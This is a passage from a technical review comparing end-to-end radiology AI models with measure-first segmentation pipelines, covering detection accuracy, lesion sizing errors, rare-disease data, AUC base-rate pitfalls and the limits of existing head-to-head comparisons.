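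RadDiagSeg-M reverses the order and produces masks as part of its answer, along with the diagnosis. Models of this type typically write a special token where a mask belongs, and a small decoder turns the model's internal numbers at that point into an outline on the image. This design suits measurement best of the four, because a doctor can look at the mask and ordinary code can compute a diameter from it. Its weakness is that the network outputs the mask and the sentence separately and nothing keeps them consistent, so the text could describe a 30 mm lesion when the mask is 20 mm wide.

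Medic-AD focuses on training tasks that teach the model to recognise abnormal regions and to compare scans taken at different times. These tasks are meant to reduce stock reports that call everything normal. They could help a model notice that a lesion has grown, but the model would still predict the amount of growth rather than measure it.

Specialist models can also remain separate from a general model and supply predictions to it. HKUST's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026) describes GSCo, in which small specialist models support a large general model that makes the final decision. On 24 diagnosis datasets, the combination did better than the general model or the specialists alone. Adapting to a new task requires training only a small specialist, and training the whole set took about a hundredth of the computing needed to adapt the large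 model. The specialists in GSCo supply diagnoses rather than measurements such as diameters, but a segmentation model with measuring code could be used in the same way.

### Comparing the routes

| | End-to-end model | Measuring first |
|---|---|---|
| Finding disease | RADAR did better than 23 of 26 radiologists on 300 scans | RadGPT found far more tumours than five end-to-end models, with many false alarms |
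| Sizes | Neuro-VL's errors averaged 7 to 9 mm on brain tumours | RadGPT was within 10% for 29 of 31 real tumours |
| Range of findings | 146 for RADAR | Those for which someone has written a measurement |
| Training labels | Reports that hospitals already have | Masks of lesions and organs |
| Checking a number | Measure the lesion again | Look at the mask and rerun the code |

The sizes in the table come from different scans and organs, and the RadGPT figure leaves out tumours it missed, so the two can't be compared directly.

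The best argument for end-to-end training is its range. Radiologists' reports already describe thousands of things, and a model can learn to recognize them without extra labeling. By contrast, DAMO Academy told 澎湃新闻 that a model for a single disease typically takes two years to train because people have to label the images by hand. Measured features also have to be added for each new kind of finding. MedScribe, for example, had no useful feature for enlarged lymph nodes and never reported them correctly.

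The best argument for measuring first is that a doctor can check individual numbers. If Neuro-VL reports a 28 mm tumour as 36 mm, the doctor has only the sentence and has to open the scan and measure again. If a measurement program makes the same error, the doctor can look at the outline it drew and see that it includes 8 mm of swelling. Zhao and colleagues warn that Neuro-VL's written reasoning and attention maps don't show that the stated reasons are the real ones. They also list the lack of tool use as a limitation, so they don't present end-to-end training as a replacement for every tool.

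#### Rare disease

There is little direct evidence on how well either route handles rare disease. For a condition that appears in one examination in 10,000, Neuro-VL's training set would contain about 91 cases, while a collection the size of RadGPT's 9,262 scans would contain about one. Learning from routine reports therefore provides many more examples, although 91 may still be too few to teach a model to write anything specific.

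Learning from unlabelled or loosely labelled scans can also reduce the number of examples needed later. *Pillar-0* (2025), a general radiology model from the University of California, exceeded an AUC of 0.95 at detecting bleeding in the brain with a twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model used. Brain bleeds aren't rare, so this result only suggests that the same reduction could apply to rare conditions.

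A high average AUC can also hide poor performance where it matters. If a test with an AUC of 0.913 finds 83% of patients with a disease and clears 83% of those without it, and one patient in 1,000 has the disease, then among 10,000 patients:

- 10 have the disease, and the test finds about 8 of them.
- 9,990 don't, and the test flags about 1,700 of them.
- Only about one flagged patient in 200 is really ill.

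A measuring system can calculate a diameter from any mask, including the mask of a tumour no one has seen before, but its segmentation model has to mark the tumour first and may not recognise an unusual one. If the model marks it correctly, the system, unlike a report-trained model, can give the doctor a correct measurement even when it can't name the disease.

#### Head-to-head tests

Three sets of experiments compared end-to-end models with separate measurement on the same cases. RadGPT was far better at finding tumours than five end-to-end models, but none of the five had as much training data for its part of the body as Neuro-VL or RADAR had for theirs. MedScribe's measurements did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on chest CT, but Gemini was a general model with no special training on those scans. In MedVision, the model trained to measure and BiomedParse each did better than the other on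 one measure of lesion size, although BiomedParse had no extra training on those datasets.

Each of these comparisons tests a strong version of one approach against a weak version of the other. The results are all compatible with a large, specialised end-to-end model catching up with measurement software on detection while the software remains better at measuring size.

Testing this would not take much new data. The Neuro-VL weights are public, and so are the brain tumour scans, with expert masks, on which Zhao and colleagues measured its errors. A team could run a segmentation model and fixed code on the same tumours, and also give Neuro-VL the computed sizes to see whether they improve its reports or have no effect.
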